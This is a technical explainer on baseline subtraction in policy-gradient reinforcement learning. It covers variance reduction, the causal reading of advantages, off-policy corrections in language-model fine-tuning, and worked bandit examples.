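# Advantage functions and baseline subtraction in policy gradients: variance reduction or causal isolation?

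## Policy gradients, values and causal effects: the terms needed

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns from numerical rewards by trial and error. Policy-gradient methods represent the agent's rule for choosing actions as a function with adjustable parameters. After each stretch of experience, they adjust the parameters so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Most versions in use first subtract a baseline from the reward. The baseline is an estimate of the reward the agent could expect in that situation before choosing an action, and the remainder is an estimate of the action's "advantage". Textbooks mostly present the subtraction as a way to reduce noise. Another line of work makes the stronger claim that it isolates what the action itself caused.

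An agent might earn about 100 whatever it does, but slightly more on average if it goes right than if it goes left. A rule that strengthens whatever action came before a reward will strengthen both actions. This makes it hard for the agent to learn which action is better, because it has to learn from the small difference between two large pushes in opposite directions.

### States, returns and values

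Lehmann (2024) sets out the standard definitions in full in *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They start from a Markov decision process, in which the agent observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward at each step. The reward and the next state depend only on s and a, possibly with some randomness, so the state has to contain everything relevant about the situation. This is a strong assumption. Murphy (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that it amounts to supposing that the agent's observations reveal the environment's hidden state.

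The policy π(a|s) is the probability with which the agent takes action a in state s. The return G is the sum of rewards from a given step onwards, where each later reward shrinks by a further factor γ, the discount, a number between 0 and 1:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

The state value V(s) is the expected return from s when the policy chooses every action. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return when the agent takes a in s and the policy chooses every later action. Averaging Q over the policy's own choices gives back V:

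V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a)

The advantage of an action is its value minus the value of the state, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Since V(s) is the mean of Q(s,a) weighted by the policy's action probabilities, the advantages in any state average to zero under the policy. If one action that the policy sometimes takes has a positive advantage, another must have a negative one.

Learning is on-policy when the data come from the policy being trained, and off-policy when they come from another policy. The score is ∇ log π(a|s), the gradient of the log-probability of an action with respect to the policy's parameters θ. Moving θ a small step in this direction makes action a more likely in state s.

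### REINFORCE and the policy gradient theorem

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, put these pieces together in a class of algorithms called REINFORCE. In the simplest version the agent acts, waits for the return, and then moves its parameters:

θ ← θ + α G ∇ log π(a|s)

Here α is a small step size. A high return produces a big step towards repeating the action, and a negative return produces a step away from it. Williams's general rule subtracted a "reinforcement baseline" from the reward, so the subtraction has been part of the method from the start. The baseline may not depend on the action just taken. Williams proved that, with any such baseline and a common step size, the average update equals α times the gradient of expected reward. The theory gave no basis for choosing among baselines, and Williams reported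 only a general belief that comparing each reward with a running estimate of reward worked better.

In an episode of many steps, the algorithm multiplies each action's score by the return from that step on. Murphy shows that rewards from earlier steps drop out because an action cannot change a reward that has already arrived. The standard algorithm therefore uses some causal reasoning even without a baseline.

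Write J(θ) for the expected return from the start of an episode. Changing θ alters J in two ways: the agent chooses differently in the states it meets, and it then goes on to meet different states. The second effect looks hard to compute, since it runs through the environment's unknown dynamics. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that the gradient needs no separate term for it:

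∇J(θ) = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Q(s,a)

The weight d(s) counts the expected visits to state s, with later visits discounted. This is the policy gradient theorem. Because ∇π equals π times ∇ log π, the inner sum is an average over the policy's own actions, and the theorem can also take this form, with states weighted by d and actions drawn from π:

∇J(θ) = E[ Q(s,a) ∇ log π(a|s) ]

To prove the theorem, we apply the product rule to V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a), which splits ∇V(s) into a sum of ∇π(a|s) Q(s,a) terms and a sum of π(a|s) ∇Q(s,a) terms. The immediate reward and the transition probabilities don't depend on θ, so ∇Q(s,a) is γ times the expected value of ∇V at the next state. That ∇V splits in the same way, and so on through the episode. Adding up all the ∇π terms weights each state by its visits and gives the theorem. In practice Q is unknown, but the observed return G is an unbiased sample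 of it, and replacing Q with G gives REINFORCE.

### One state, two actions

The agent that earns about 100 needs only one state and one step per episode. Let Q(right) = 102 and Q(left) = 100. Individual returns may scatter around these averages, but for the arithmetic take each return as equal to its average. A single parameter θ, the logit, sets the probability p of going right:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

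Williams called this a Bernoulli-logistic unit. Its score is 1 − p after going right and −p after going left. The state's value is V = 102p + 100(1 − p) = 100 + 2p, and differentiating with respect to θ gives the true gradient, 2p(1 − p).

At p = 0.5, the true gradient is 0.5. After an episode that goes right, REINFORCE without a baseline changes θ by 102 × 0.5 = 51 times the step size. After an episode that goes left, it changes θ by 100 × (−0.5) = −50 times the step size, which makes going left more likely. Both episodes are equally likely, so the average change is 0.5 times the step size, as the theorem requires, but each individual change is about 100 times as large as that average.

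| p | V | A(right) | A(left) | True gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100.2 | 1.8 | −0.2 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 101.8 | 0.2 | −1.8 | 0.18 |

Going right is worth 2 more than going left in every row. But the advantage of going right is never 2, and it shrinks as the policy comes to favour right, because the policy's average value gets closer to the value of going right. Calling the advantage "the effect of the action" is therefore incomplete without saying what the action is compared with.

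### Three questions about an action

Causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with cause and effect, separates three questions that people often confuse in everyday speech. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, arranges them in a hierarchy of association, intervention and counterfactuals. Aspirin can illustrate all three.

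The conditional question is how likely an outcome y is given that one sees x, written P(y|x), and it can be answered from records alone. For example, people who took an aspirin this morning are probably more likely to have a headache than people who took none, since a headache is the usual reason for taking one. This probability reflects who takes aspirin at least as much as what aspirin does.

Now suppose that a coin toss decides who gets the tablet. Whether the headache will then go is the interventional question, written P(y|do(x)). *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) defines the do-operator as replacing the mechanism that normally determines x with a constant and leaving every other mechanism unchanged. Here, this cuts the link from having a headache to taking a tablet but doesn't change how the body responds to aspirin.

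A counterfactual question is about a particular case that has already happened. Suppose Anna took an aspirin at nine and her headache was gone by ten. Would it have gone without the aspirin? An answer has to take into account everything about Anna's morning, including the outcome, and change only whether she took the aspirin. As Pearl points out, a controlled trial cannot in general settle this kind of question, because nobody can rerun the trial on the people who took the drug to see what would have happened without it. Similarly, records alone, however many, cannot in general settle questions one level down, about interventions.

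Park and Lee describe a clinic where the treatment with the higher recovery rate in the records would do worse if given to everyone. Patients' ages are rescaled and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Doctors give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth and treatment 1 to everyone else. Patients on treatment 0 recover if their rescaled age is below 0.4. The threshold for treatment 1 is lower, and although the example doesn't give an exact figure, we can use 0.3. The clinic's records then show that nobody on treatment 0 recovers, while 37.5% of those on treatment 1 do. But if the whole population received the same treatment, 40% would recover under treatment 0 and 30% under treatment 1. Age is a confounder, a common cause of treatment and recovery, so a comparison that ignores it mostly measures the difference in age between the two groups.

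The same model also gives counterfactual probabilities. A patient who received treatment 1 and did not recover must have an age between 0.3 and 0.8. Treatment 0 would have helped only if that age is below 0.4, so the probability that it would have helped is 0.1/0.5, or 20%. The probability of recovery under treatment 0 is therefore 0%, 40% or 20%, depending on the question.

For an agent, the outcome is the return and the background facts are the state. The answer to the conditional question is E[G | s, a], and the answer to the interventional one is E[G | s, do(a)]. The counterfactual question is what return another action would have produced, given s, the action taken and the return received. Suppose returns do vary, and one episode in which the agent went right had a return of only 97. Q(left) = 100 does not imply that going left would have produced 100 in that episode, because the same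 bad luck might have lowered the return either way.

As defined above, Q is a conditional expectation. Whether it can also be used to answer the interventional question depends on how the actions were chosen. An agent that draws its own actions at random from π is in effect running an experiment, so Park and Lee place multi-armed bandits, which are one-state problems like the running example, at the level of intervention.

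### A dictionary between the fields

Reinforcement learning and causal inference use different names for many of the same objects. *Policy‑Gradient Methods* (Lal, 2025) matches the terms for readers who know causal inference. It is an informal note written with several language models as co-authors, but its entries are easy to check against the definitions.

| Reinforcement learning | Causal inference | Common role |
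|---|---|---|
| State s | Covariates | Facts available before the choice |
| Action a | Treatment | The choice itself |
| Return G | Outcome | The result that matters |
| Policy π | Propensity score | Probability of each choice, given those facts |
| Action value Q | Outcome model | Expected result of a choice, given those facts |
| Baseline b | Regression adjustment | Prediction of the result that ignores the choice |

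The match is close but not perfect. A researcher with hospital records usually has to estimate the propensity score, whereas an on-policy agent has the exact value because it computes it to choose an action. Unlike the outcome model of a one-off trial, Q also includes every later decision, so the "treatment" is "do this now, then follow the policy". Lal calls Q a counterfactual reward, following the common use of "counterfactual" for any outcome under a hypothetical treatment. In Pearl's stricter scheme, Q is interventional because it averages over all cases in state s after setting the action, without using knowledge of how a particular episode turned out.

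Lal shows that, with two actions and one step, the gradient is the treatment effect multiplied by the sensitivity of the policy, meaning how fast the probability of treatment changes with the parameters. In the running example, the effect is 102 − 100 = 2 and the sensitivity is p(1 − p), which gives the 2p(1 − p) found earlier. The 100 that both actions share cancels in the subtraction, so no baseline is needed to remove it. It reappears only because the agent must estimate the gradient from one sampled action at a time.

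### Two readings of the subtraction

On one reading, the baseline is a control variate, a quantity with a known average that is subtracted from a noisy estimate to reduce its variance without changing its average. The shared 100 carries no information about which action is better, so subtracting it removes only noise. Murphy introduces baselines as a way to reduce variance. Sutton and colleagues remark that adding an arbitrary function of the state does not affect their theorems but can substantially affect the variance of the estimates.

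In the other reading, V(s) is the expected return if the policy is left to choose the action, and Q(s,a) − V(s) is what a particular action adds. *Direct Advantage Estimation* (Pan, Gürtler and colleagues, 2021) gives both readings. It introduces the baseline as a control variate, then interprets the advantage as the causal effect of an action relative to what would normally have happened, for environments that the agent observes fully. *Breaking Habits* (2025) goes further and argues that training on advantages helps agents shed spurious correlations that their own policy introduced.

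Under both readings, a baseline close to V is a good choice, but the readings differ on other baselines. Suppose p = 0.5 and we subtract 90 from the returns instead of V = 101. Going right then gets +12 and going left gets +10. As a control variate, 90 works fairly well, because the pushes on θ are 6 and −5 rather than the 51 and −50 we get with no baseline, and they still average 0.5. But it is wrong as a measure of what each action contributed, because it gives +10 to the worse of the two actions. The causal reading therefore adds something to the statistical one only if a baseline near V helps the agent in a way that lower variance does not already explain.

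## Why subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged

Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update if the agent learns from its own actions and the baseline doesn't depend on the action. The expected gradient is the same whether the baseline is 0, 90 or a million.

### The proof

Subtracting b(s) from the return takes b(s) ∇ log π(a|s) away from each update. To find what that amounts to on average, fix a state s and let the agent draw its action from π:

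Σₐ π(a|s) b(s) ∇ log π(a|s)

The baseline is the same number for every action, so it comes out of the sum:

b(s) Σₐ π(a|s) ∇ log π(a|s)

Since ∇ log π equals ∇π divided by π, the π in front cancels:

b(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s)

A sum of gradients is the gradient of the sum, and the probabilities sum to one whatever θ is:

b(s) ∇ Σₐ π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The action probabilities always sum to 1, so changing θ can move probability from one action to another but cannot make every action more likely at once. A baseline that is the same for every action therefore adds zero to the gradient on average. In the running example, the score is 1 − p with probability p and −p with probability 1 − p, so its average is p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0.

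The proof holds for any baseline b(s) whose value carries no information about which action the agent drew. The baseline doesn't have to be a good estimate of anything, so it can come from an untrained network or even a random number generator. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the result with the same condition, that the baseline is independent of the action. Williams proved this invariance for REINFORCE, and it explains why Sutton and colleagues could write the gradient in a form that works with either an approximate action-value function or an approximate advantage function. The exact functions differ only by V(s), which is a baseline.

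### The gradient as a covariance

The proof shows that the score has mean zero in every state. When one of two quantities has mean zero, the average of their product equals their covariance, so the contribution of state s to the gradient is

E[ G ∇ log π(a|s) | s ] = Cov( ∇ log π(a|s), G | s )

Adding a constant to one of the quantities leaves a covariance as it was, which proves the invariance again in a single step. Another standard identity for covariances makes the structure clearer. Draw two actions a and a′ independently from the policy in the same state. Then the covariance equals

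½ E[ (∇ log π(a|s) − ∇ log π(a′|s)) (Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′)) ]

Only differences between the Q-values of actions in the same state appear here, and the general level of the returns has dropped out. With two actions and a logit, the two draws differ with probability 2p(1 − p) and their scores then differ by 1, so the gradient is once more the treatment effect times the policy's sensitivity:

p(1 − p) (Q(right) − Q(left))

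Lal also connects this product to a known quantity in causal inference. Raising the logit slightly multiplies the odds of going right by a fixed factor, which statisticians call an incremental propensity-score intervention. The product is the rate at which the expected outcome changes as the logit rises.

With more than two actions, each with its own logit, the covariance for the logit of action k is π(k|s) (Q(s,k) − V(s)). The advantage therefore appears in the exact gradient even without subtracting a baseline.

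The table shows the change in θ, in units of the step size, after each kind of episode in the running example.

| p | Baseline | After going right | After going left | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 51 | −50 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | V = 101 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | none | 10.2 | −90 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 1.2 | −9 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | V = 101.8 | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.18 |

With V as the baseline, both kinds of episode push towards going right.

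Any contrast between actions is therefore already in the gradient before the subtraction. An agent that could compute exact gradients would follow the same path with any baseline or none. The subtraction also cannot correct a wrong contrast. Suppose something distorts the returns so that going left appears to be worth 105. At p = 0.5 the expected update is then 0.25 × (102 − 105) = −0.75, which favours the wrong action, and it stays at −0.75 with every baseline. So if training on advantages helps agents stop relying on spurious correlations, as *Breaking Habits* argues, the mechanism must be something other than the expected policy gradient. It might be the noise of finite samples, or what a network learns while it estimates values.

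### Rewards from before the action

The same identity is what allows REINFORCE to ignore rewards from before the action. The derivation starts from the whole episode, whose probability is a product of environment terms, which don't contain θ, and policy terms, which do. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the scores survive differentiation:

∇J(θ) = E[ G₀ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

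In this form every score multiplies the return of the entire episode, including rewards that arrived before the action. Lal splits that return at step t:

G₀ = (r₀ + γ r₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹ rₜ₋₁) + γᵗ Gₜ

By the time the agent chooses aₜ, the bracket is a fixed number. It acts as a baseline that depends on the history instead of the state alone. Given that history the score still averages to zero, so the bracket contributes nothing, and the gradient becomes

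∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

Suppose a coin toss gives the agent in the running example a bonus of 0 or 50 before it chooses. If we don't subtract the bonus, the updates at p = 0.5 are 51 or 76 after going right and −50 or −75 after going left, and their average is still 0.5.

Textbooks and lecture notes often call this step "causality", which is a fair name, although the step uses only the order of events. If the coin toss came after the choice, the bonus would be just as irrelevant, and its contribution to the gradient would also average to zero because it is uncorrelated with the score. But the algorithm would have to keep the bonus in the return, because a later reward might depend on the action and timing alone can't rule that out.

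### Baselines that depend on the action

If the baseline differs between actions, it no longer comes out of the sum in the proof. Write it as b(s,a). The expected update is now the covariance of the score with Q − b, which for two actions is

p(1 − p) [ (Q(right) − b(right)) − (Q(left) − b(left)) ]

If b equals Q, the expected update is zero and the agent learns nothing. If b is 103 for going right and 100 for going left, the expected update is −0.25 at p = 0.5, so the agent learns to go left. Adding Σₐ ∇π(a|s) b(s,a) back to the update corrects this, but it requires a value of b for every action, not just the one the agent took.

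A baseline's dependence on the action is sometimes easy to miss. Suppose a group baseline is the mean return of K actions that the agent sampled independently in the same state, including the action being evaluated. The other K − 1 returns don't change the expected gradient, but including the action's own return multiplies it by 1 − 1/K. With eight samples, the expected gradient is an eighth smaller but keeps its direction, so this case is fairly harmless. A baseline that uses events from after the action is riskier, because the action may have influenced those events.

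### Data from another policy

The proof also assumes that the average over actions is weighted by π, the same policy we differentiate. If another policy μ chose the actions, the average score is Σₐ μ(a|s) ∇ log π(a|s). Because ∇ log π = ∇π/π, and μ does not cancel the π in the denominator, this sum is generally not zero.

Suppose the data in the running example come from an older policy that went right only 20% of the time. The average score is then 0.2 − p, which is −0.3 at p = 0.5, so each extra unit of baseline adds 0.3 to the expected update. The table shows the result and where p ends up if the agent starts at p = 0.5 and keeps training on exact averages of this data.

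| Baseline | Expected update at p = 0.5 | Final probability of going right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −29.8 | 20% |
| 90 | −2.8 | 23% |
| 99 | −0.1 | 43% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 100% |
| 101 | 0.5 | 100% |

If the data were on-policy, every row would show 0.5 and 100%. With a baseline of 0, the agent reinforces every action in the data almost equally. Most of those actions were "left", so the agent ends up copying the older policy.

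The classical remedy is to multiply each update by the importance ratio π(a|s)/μ(a|s). That restores the missing π, and the baseline term vanishes again. In the example the ratios are 2.5 for going right and 0.625 for going left, and the expected update is 0.5 with any baseline. In a long episode the ratio becomes a product over steps. The baseline term needs the ratios up to and including the action, while each reward needs the ratios up to its own step. (Lal's note stops the product at the action for the whole return. That looks like a slip, because later rewards depend on later choices, which the older policy made.)

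These products cause trouble in training large language models, where an episode is a response of many tokens and the data often come from an outdated copy of the model. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) note in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* that the variance of the full ratio typically grows exponentially with the number of steps. Many methods for language models therefore omit the full correction, which makes the choice of baseline matter a great deal.

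*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in that case, subtracting a constant c from the rewards adds −c KL(μ‖π) to the training loss. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The added term pulls the policy π towards the sampling policy μ when c is negative and pushes it away when c is positive. When π equals μ, the divergence is at its minimum and has zero gradient, which recovers the on-policy result that the baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

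Without importance ratios, incorrect responses with negative rewards are dangerous because training can keep improving its objective indefinitely by making them less likely. Lowering the baseline until no reward is negative prevents this, but the model no longer learns from the worst responses. Le Roux and colleagues instead propose TOPR, an algorithm that gives correct responses full weight and weights incorrect ones by the importance ratio, capped at 1. An incorrect response then loses its influence as the model stops producing it.

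They tested the baseline by training Llama 3 8B, an open language model, on grade-school maths problems, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. With these rewards, a baseline of c multiplies the weight of correct responses by 1 − c and that of incorrect ones by 1 + c, so it works like a change in the mix of training data. One training set of 50,000 responses was 10% correct and another was 50% correct. In both, test accuracy peaked when correct responses made up around 10–20% of the total weight. For the half-correct set, that range corresponds to baselines between 0.6 and 0.8, although the mean reward was 0. For the other set, it corresponds to baselines between about −0.4 and 0, although the mean reward was −0.8. In both cases the best baseline was well above the mean reward, so it can't be interpreted as an estimate of V.

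Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, give nearly the opposite advice. Their method, AsymRE, uses no ratios. They proved that, for a policy with a separate logit for each response, the mean reward of the sampling policy is a critical value for the baseline. If the baseline is below this value, training converges to a policy at least as good as the sampling policy, usually one that still uses a range of responses. If the baseline is at or above it, the policy generally narrows to a single response. Exactly at the critical value, that response is the one with the largest μ(y)(r(y) − V), where μ(y) is the sampling policy's probability of response y, r(y) is its reward and V is the baseline. Training can therefore favor a mediocre response that the sampling policy produced often over a better one that it produced rarely.

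A simulation with 100 possible actions showed the same jump. The sampling policy's mean reward was about 0.54, and when the baseline crossed that value, the final policy collapsed to one action. No baseline raised the expected reward above about 0.89 in a single round of training, although the best action had a reward of 0.999. Repeating the procedure for 40 rounds, each time sampling from the latest policy, steadily improved the policy when the baseline was below the critical value. With a baseline at or above that value, the policy did not improve because it no longer sampled the better actions.

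Arnal and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B on high-school competition maths, with rewards of +1 and −1, and updated the sampling policy only every 250 steps. Their baseline was the average reward of eight responses to the same prompt, plus an adjustable shift. All seven runs with no shift collapsed, and lowering the baseline by 0.1 made training more stable.

The difference between the algorithms probably explains the conflicting advice. In TOPR, the capped ratios reduce the weight of an incorrect response as it becomes rare, so a high baseline can emphasize mistakes with little risk. In AsymRE, an incorrect response in old data keeps its full weight in the update however unlikely it has become.

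A later comparison gives AsymRE modest support. In *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), AsymRE averaged 48.4% across seven maths benchmarks in one off-policy setting, while GRPO, a common method that combines a group baseline with clipped ratios, averaged 46.4%. But GRPO did better on all three benchmarks from the AMC and AIME competitions.

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and Cao and colleagues both show that lowering the baseline by a constant is the same as adding a term that trains the model to imitate the responses in the data. Cao and colleagues interpret this as a form of pessimism, since imitation keeps the model near responses with observed rewards.

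They also prove which updates leave an optimal policy unchanged in text generation, where the state is just the prompt and the text so far. Without further changes to the objective, the update must use the full importance ratio. The alternative is to add a penalty for moving away from a reference model and set the baseline to the optimal value of reward minus penalty. At the optimum, every response then has the same penalised reward, so subtracting that value makes the update zero, whichever policy produced the data. With this penalty, the baseline is, in their words, "no longer free to choose". The argument requires deterministic transitions, which text generation has but most physical environments lack.

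*ASymPO* (2026) describes a related failure when training doesn't use the sampling policy's probabilities. The advantages in a group of responses may sum to zero, but each one multiplies a log-probability under the current model. Without the sampling policy as a common reference, those log-probabilities can drift to different scales, so the positive and negative parts of the loss no longer balance.

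### Clipped ratios

Practitioners who use importance ratios usually cap them to reduce variance. Le Roux and colleagues show that a cap leaves behind the part of the baseline term that comes from responses whose ratio exceeds the cap. In the running example, a cap of 1 reduces the ratio for going right from 2.5 to 1 and leaves the ratio for going left at 0.625. The expected update at p = 0.5 is then −14.8 with no baseline and 0.35 with a baseline of 101, while the true gradient is 0.5. With a baseline close to V, the wrong weights multiply small numbers, so the subtraction removes most of the bias here, a benefit that the on-policy theory doesn't include.

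Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, clips differently. It stops increasing the probability of an action with a positive advantage once the ratio rises above a narrow band around 1, and stops decreasing the probability of an action with a negative advantage once the ratio falls below that band. The baseline affects the sign of the advantage, so it also affects which samples stop contributing to the gradient. On the first update after fresh sampling, all ratios equal 1 and the baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. On any later update that reuses the same data, the baseline can change the expected gradient.

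### Dividing by the standard deviation

Many implementations also divide the advantages by their standard deviation. If the divisor is fixed for each state, the baseline still drops out of the expected gradient, but each state's gradient is scaled differently. With rewards of +1 and −1, the standard deviation is 1 for a prompt that the model solves half the time and about 0.2 for a prompt that it solves 99% of the time. Relative to the harder prompt, the easy prompt therefore gets about five times the weight it has in ∇J. If the divisor is computed from the same few samples as the advantages, it also depends on the sampled actions, so the expected update is generally no longer a fixed multiple of the state's gradient.

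Dividing by the standard deviation of the returns also removes the size of the gap between the two Q-values, which matters for a causal reading. When each action's return always equals its average, as in the running example, the standard deviation is this gap times √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the gradient by it leaves √(p(1 − p)), so at p = 0.5 the result is 0.5 whether going right is worth 2 more than going left or 200 more.

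## What a baseline changes in finite samples: variance and the path of learning

An agent in training updates its policy using one noisy gradient sample or the average of a small batch. Unlike the expected gradient, these estimates depend on the baseline. The table shows the running example at p = 0.9. Every return still equals its average, so all the noise comes from which action the agent draws.

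| Baseline | Update after going right | Update after going left | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10.2 | −90 | 0.18 | 904 |
| 98.6 | 0.34 | −1.26 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 100.2 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| V = 101.8 | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

Averaging n independent updates divides the variance by n. Without a baseline, the agent needs to average about 28,000 episodes before the standard error falls to 0.18, the size of the gradient, whereas with V as the baseline it needs about seven. Subtracting V therefore removes nearly all of the noise. A baseline of 100.2, which is not the value of the state, removes all of it.

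### The minimum-variance baseline

Fix a state and write S for the score. The variance of a single update is

E[ (G − b)² S² ] − ( E[ (G − b) S ] )²

The second term is the squared expected gradient, which b does not affect. Setting the derivative of the first term to zero gives −2 E[ (G − b) S² ] = 0, so the variance is smallest at

b* = E[ G S² ] / E[ S² ]

This is an average return that weights each action by its probability times its squared score. If the policy has many parameters, the squared length of the score vector replaces S².

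The state value solves a different problem. It minimises E[ (G − b)² ], the squared error of a prediction of the return, without the weights. In the running example the two averages are

V = p Q(right) + (1 − p) Q(left)

b* = (1 − p) Q(right) + p Q(left)

The weights are swapped. An action that the agent seldom takes has a large score, so a gap between its return and the baseline changes θ a lot, and b* must be close to that return. At p = 0.9, the agent goes left only a tenth of the time, but the return from going left gets nine tenths of the weight, so b* is 100.2.

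In general, V and b* differ by a covariance:

V = b* − Cov(G, S²) / E[ S² ]

*On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) points out that the optimal baseline equals the value function V if the return is uncorrelated with the squared score. In *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines*, Keane and Gao (2022) prove that V is optimal if the squared score is the same for every action, but they expect this condition to hold rarely in practice. In the running example, it holds only at p = 0.5.

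So a designer who cared only about variance and could compute b* would not choose V. The difference also matters for the causal reading, because V depends only on the environment and the policy's action probabilities, whereas b* also depends on how the policy's parameters produce those probabilities. Keane and Gao derive a separate minimum-variance baseline for each parameter. With these baselines, one action in one episode has as many "advantages" as the network has parameters, and it is hard to see how all of them could be the effect of the action.

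Yet V is the usual choice, perhaps because it is easier to learn than the optimal state-dependent baseline, b*. In theory, using V instead of b* can leave much more variance. Keane and Gao describe a gambler who flips a coin twice and wins $1 for two tails, $2 for two heads and $4 for one of each. A policy gradient has to find the best probability of heads, which is 3/5. In this example b* removes all the variance, while raising the payoffs can make the variance under V arbitrarily large. But b* is a ratio of two expectations that the agent has to estimate. When Keane and Gao froze a set of policies for two simulated control tasks and trained each baseline on 100,000 transitions, the learned b* left more variance than the learned V. They suspect that the network had not fitted b* well enough. The popularity of V is therefore weak evidence for the causal reading.

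### Three sources of variance

The choice between V and b* also matters less once returns vary for reasons other than the action. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, split the variance of a policy-gradient estimate into three parts. For an agent that uses full returns, they are:

- Later chance: E[ Var( G S | s, a ) ]
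- Action: E[ Var( (Q(s,a) − b) S | s ) ]
- State: Var( E[ Q(s,a) S | s ] )

Policy gradient estimates vary because the same action in the same state can lead to different returns, the agent tries only one of its possible actions, and it visits only some of the states. The baseline affects only the variance that comes from sampling actions.

In the table above, all the variance is the action part, because there is only one state and nothing random happens after the action. If the returns instead vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 10, the later-chance part is p(1 − p) × 100 = 9 for every baseline. The total variance is then about 913 without a baseline, 9.23 with V and 9 with b*. The variance with V is less than 3% higher than with b*, and most of it comes from the later-chance part.

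Because of that luck, subtracting V from a single episode's return doesn't isolate what the action contributed. If the agent goes right and gets a return of 97, the difference is −4.8, although going right is the better action. Over many episodes in which the agent goes right, the average of G − V approaches the advantage, 0.2.

Tucker and colleagues used their decomposition to check a series of papers that had made the baseline depend on the action, with a correction term to keep the expected gradient unchanged. Those papers reported large gains and attributed them to lower variance. On a simple task where the variances can be computed almost exactly, the action part was by far the largest without a baseline, and subtracting V brought it well below the later-chance part. On a simulated humanoid, with full returns, the later-chance part again made up most of the variance that remained after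 subtracting V. Even a perfect action-dependent baseline, which would bring the action part to zero, would have barely reduced the total.

With generalized advantage estimation, which reduces the variance from later chance events, a perfect action-dependent baseline would have helped. But the learned ones left about as much variance as learned baselines that ignored the action, and far more than exact ones. Tucker and colleagues then read the published code for three of the methods and found that it departed from the unbiased algorithms in the papers. These departures reduced variance but introduced some bias, and they explained the reported gains.

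### Equal variance, different outcomes

The argument for reducing variance rests on a standard bound from optimisation theory. Let L be a limit on how fast the gradient of J changes. A step of size α along a noisy estimate g then improves J on average by at least

(α − Lα²/2) ‖E[g]‖² − (Lα²/2) Var(g)

An on-policy baseline changes only Var(g), so this bound is the same for two baselines with equal variance. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such baselines also perform alike. The variance is a quadratic function of the baseline with its minimum at b*, so b* + ε and b* − ε have equal variance. In the running example, V = 101.8 and 98.6 are such a pair, since each is 1.6 away from b* = 100.2.

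The two baselines give updates with the same mean and variance, but the individual updates differ in direction. With V, the update makes going right more likely whichever action the agent takes. With 98.6, it makes the action just taken more likely, so an agent that happens to go left becomes more likely to go left again.

Most of Chung and colleagues' experiments used the natural policy gradient, a variant that measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy rather than the parameters. If the policy has one logit per action, sampling action a and receiving reward r changes that action's logit by α(r − b)/π(a), so rare actions get very large updates.

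One test was a bandit with three actions that always pay 1, 0.7 and 0. The policy started with a probability of only about 0.6% on the best action and 88% on the worst. Chung and colleagues plotted 15 runs for each baseline:

| Baseline | Outcome |
|---|---|
| b* − 0.5 | Policies quickly became deterministic, and some settled on the 0.7 action |
| b* | Some runs still settled on the 0.7 action |
| b* + 0.5 | Every run reached the best action |
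| V | Every run reached the best action, but slowly |

The first and third baselines have equal variance, and the minimum-variance baseline did worse than two noisier ones. A repeat with 40 runs showed the same pattern. When the starting policy was uniform, b* and V both did well, and only the lowest baseline still failed in some runs.

Chung and colleagues call the behaviour under a low baseline "committal". Even a poor action earns a reward above the baseline, so the update raises that action's probability. The agent draws its next action from the updated policy, so it is more likely to repeat the action, and each repeat raises the probability again. Most rewards fall below a high baseline, so the agent becomes less likely to repeat its last action and keeps trying alternatives.

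The loop is easiest to follow with two actions, one that always pays 1 and one that always pays 0, and a fixed baseline of −1. The worse action's reward minus the baseline is +1, so drawing it makes it more likely. If the step size is 0.5 and the agent starts at 50%, one draw of the worse action cuts the probability of the better one to 27%, a second to 16% and a third to 9%. Multiplying the chances of drawing the worse action at every step gives a probability of about 24% that the agent never tries the better one. Chung and colleagues simulated this bandit with 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. From the smallest step size to the largest, 5%, 14% and 22% of the runs ended on the worse action.

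They proved that this trap exists for the natural gradient with any fixed negative baseline in this bandit. They also proved that with the baseline b* + ε, the agent may stay on the worse action forever if ε is below −1, while the policy converges to the better action if ε is between −1 and 1. If ε is 1 or more, the baseline is too high to guarantee convergence. The policy still comes arbitrarily close to always choosing the better action, but it may not stay there.

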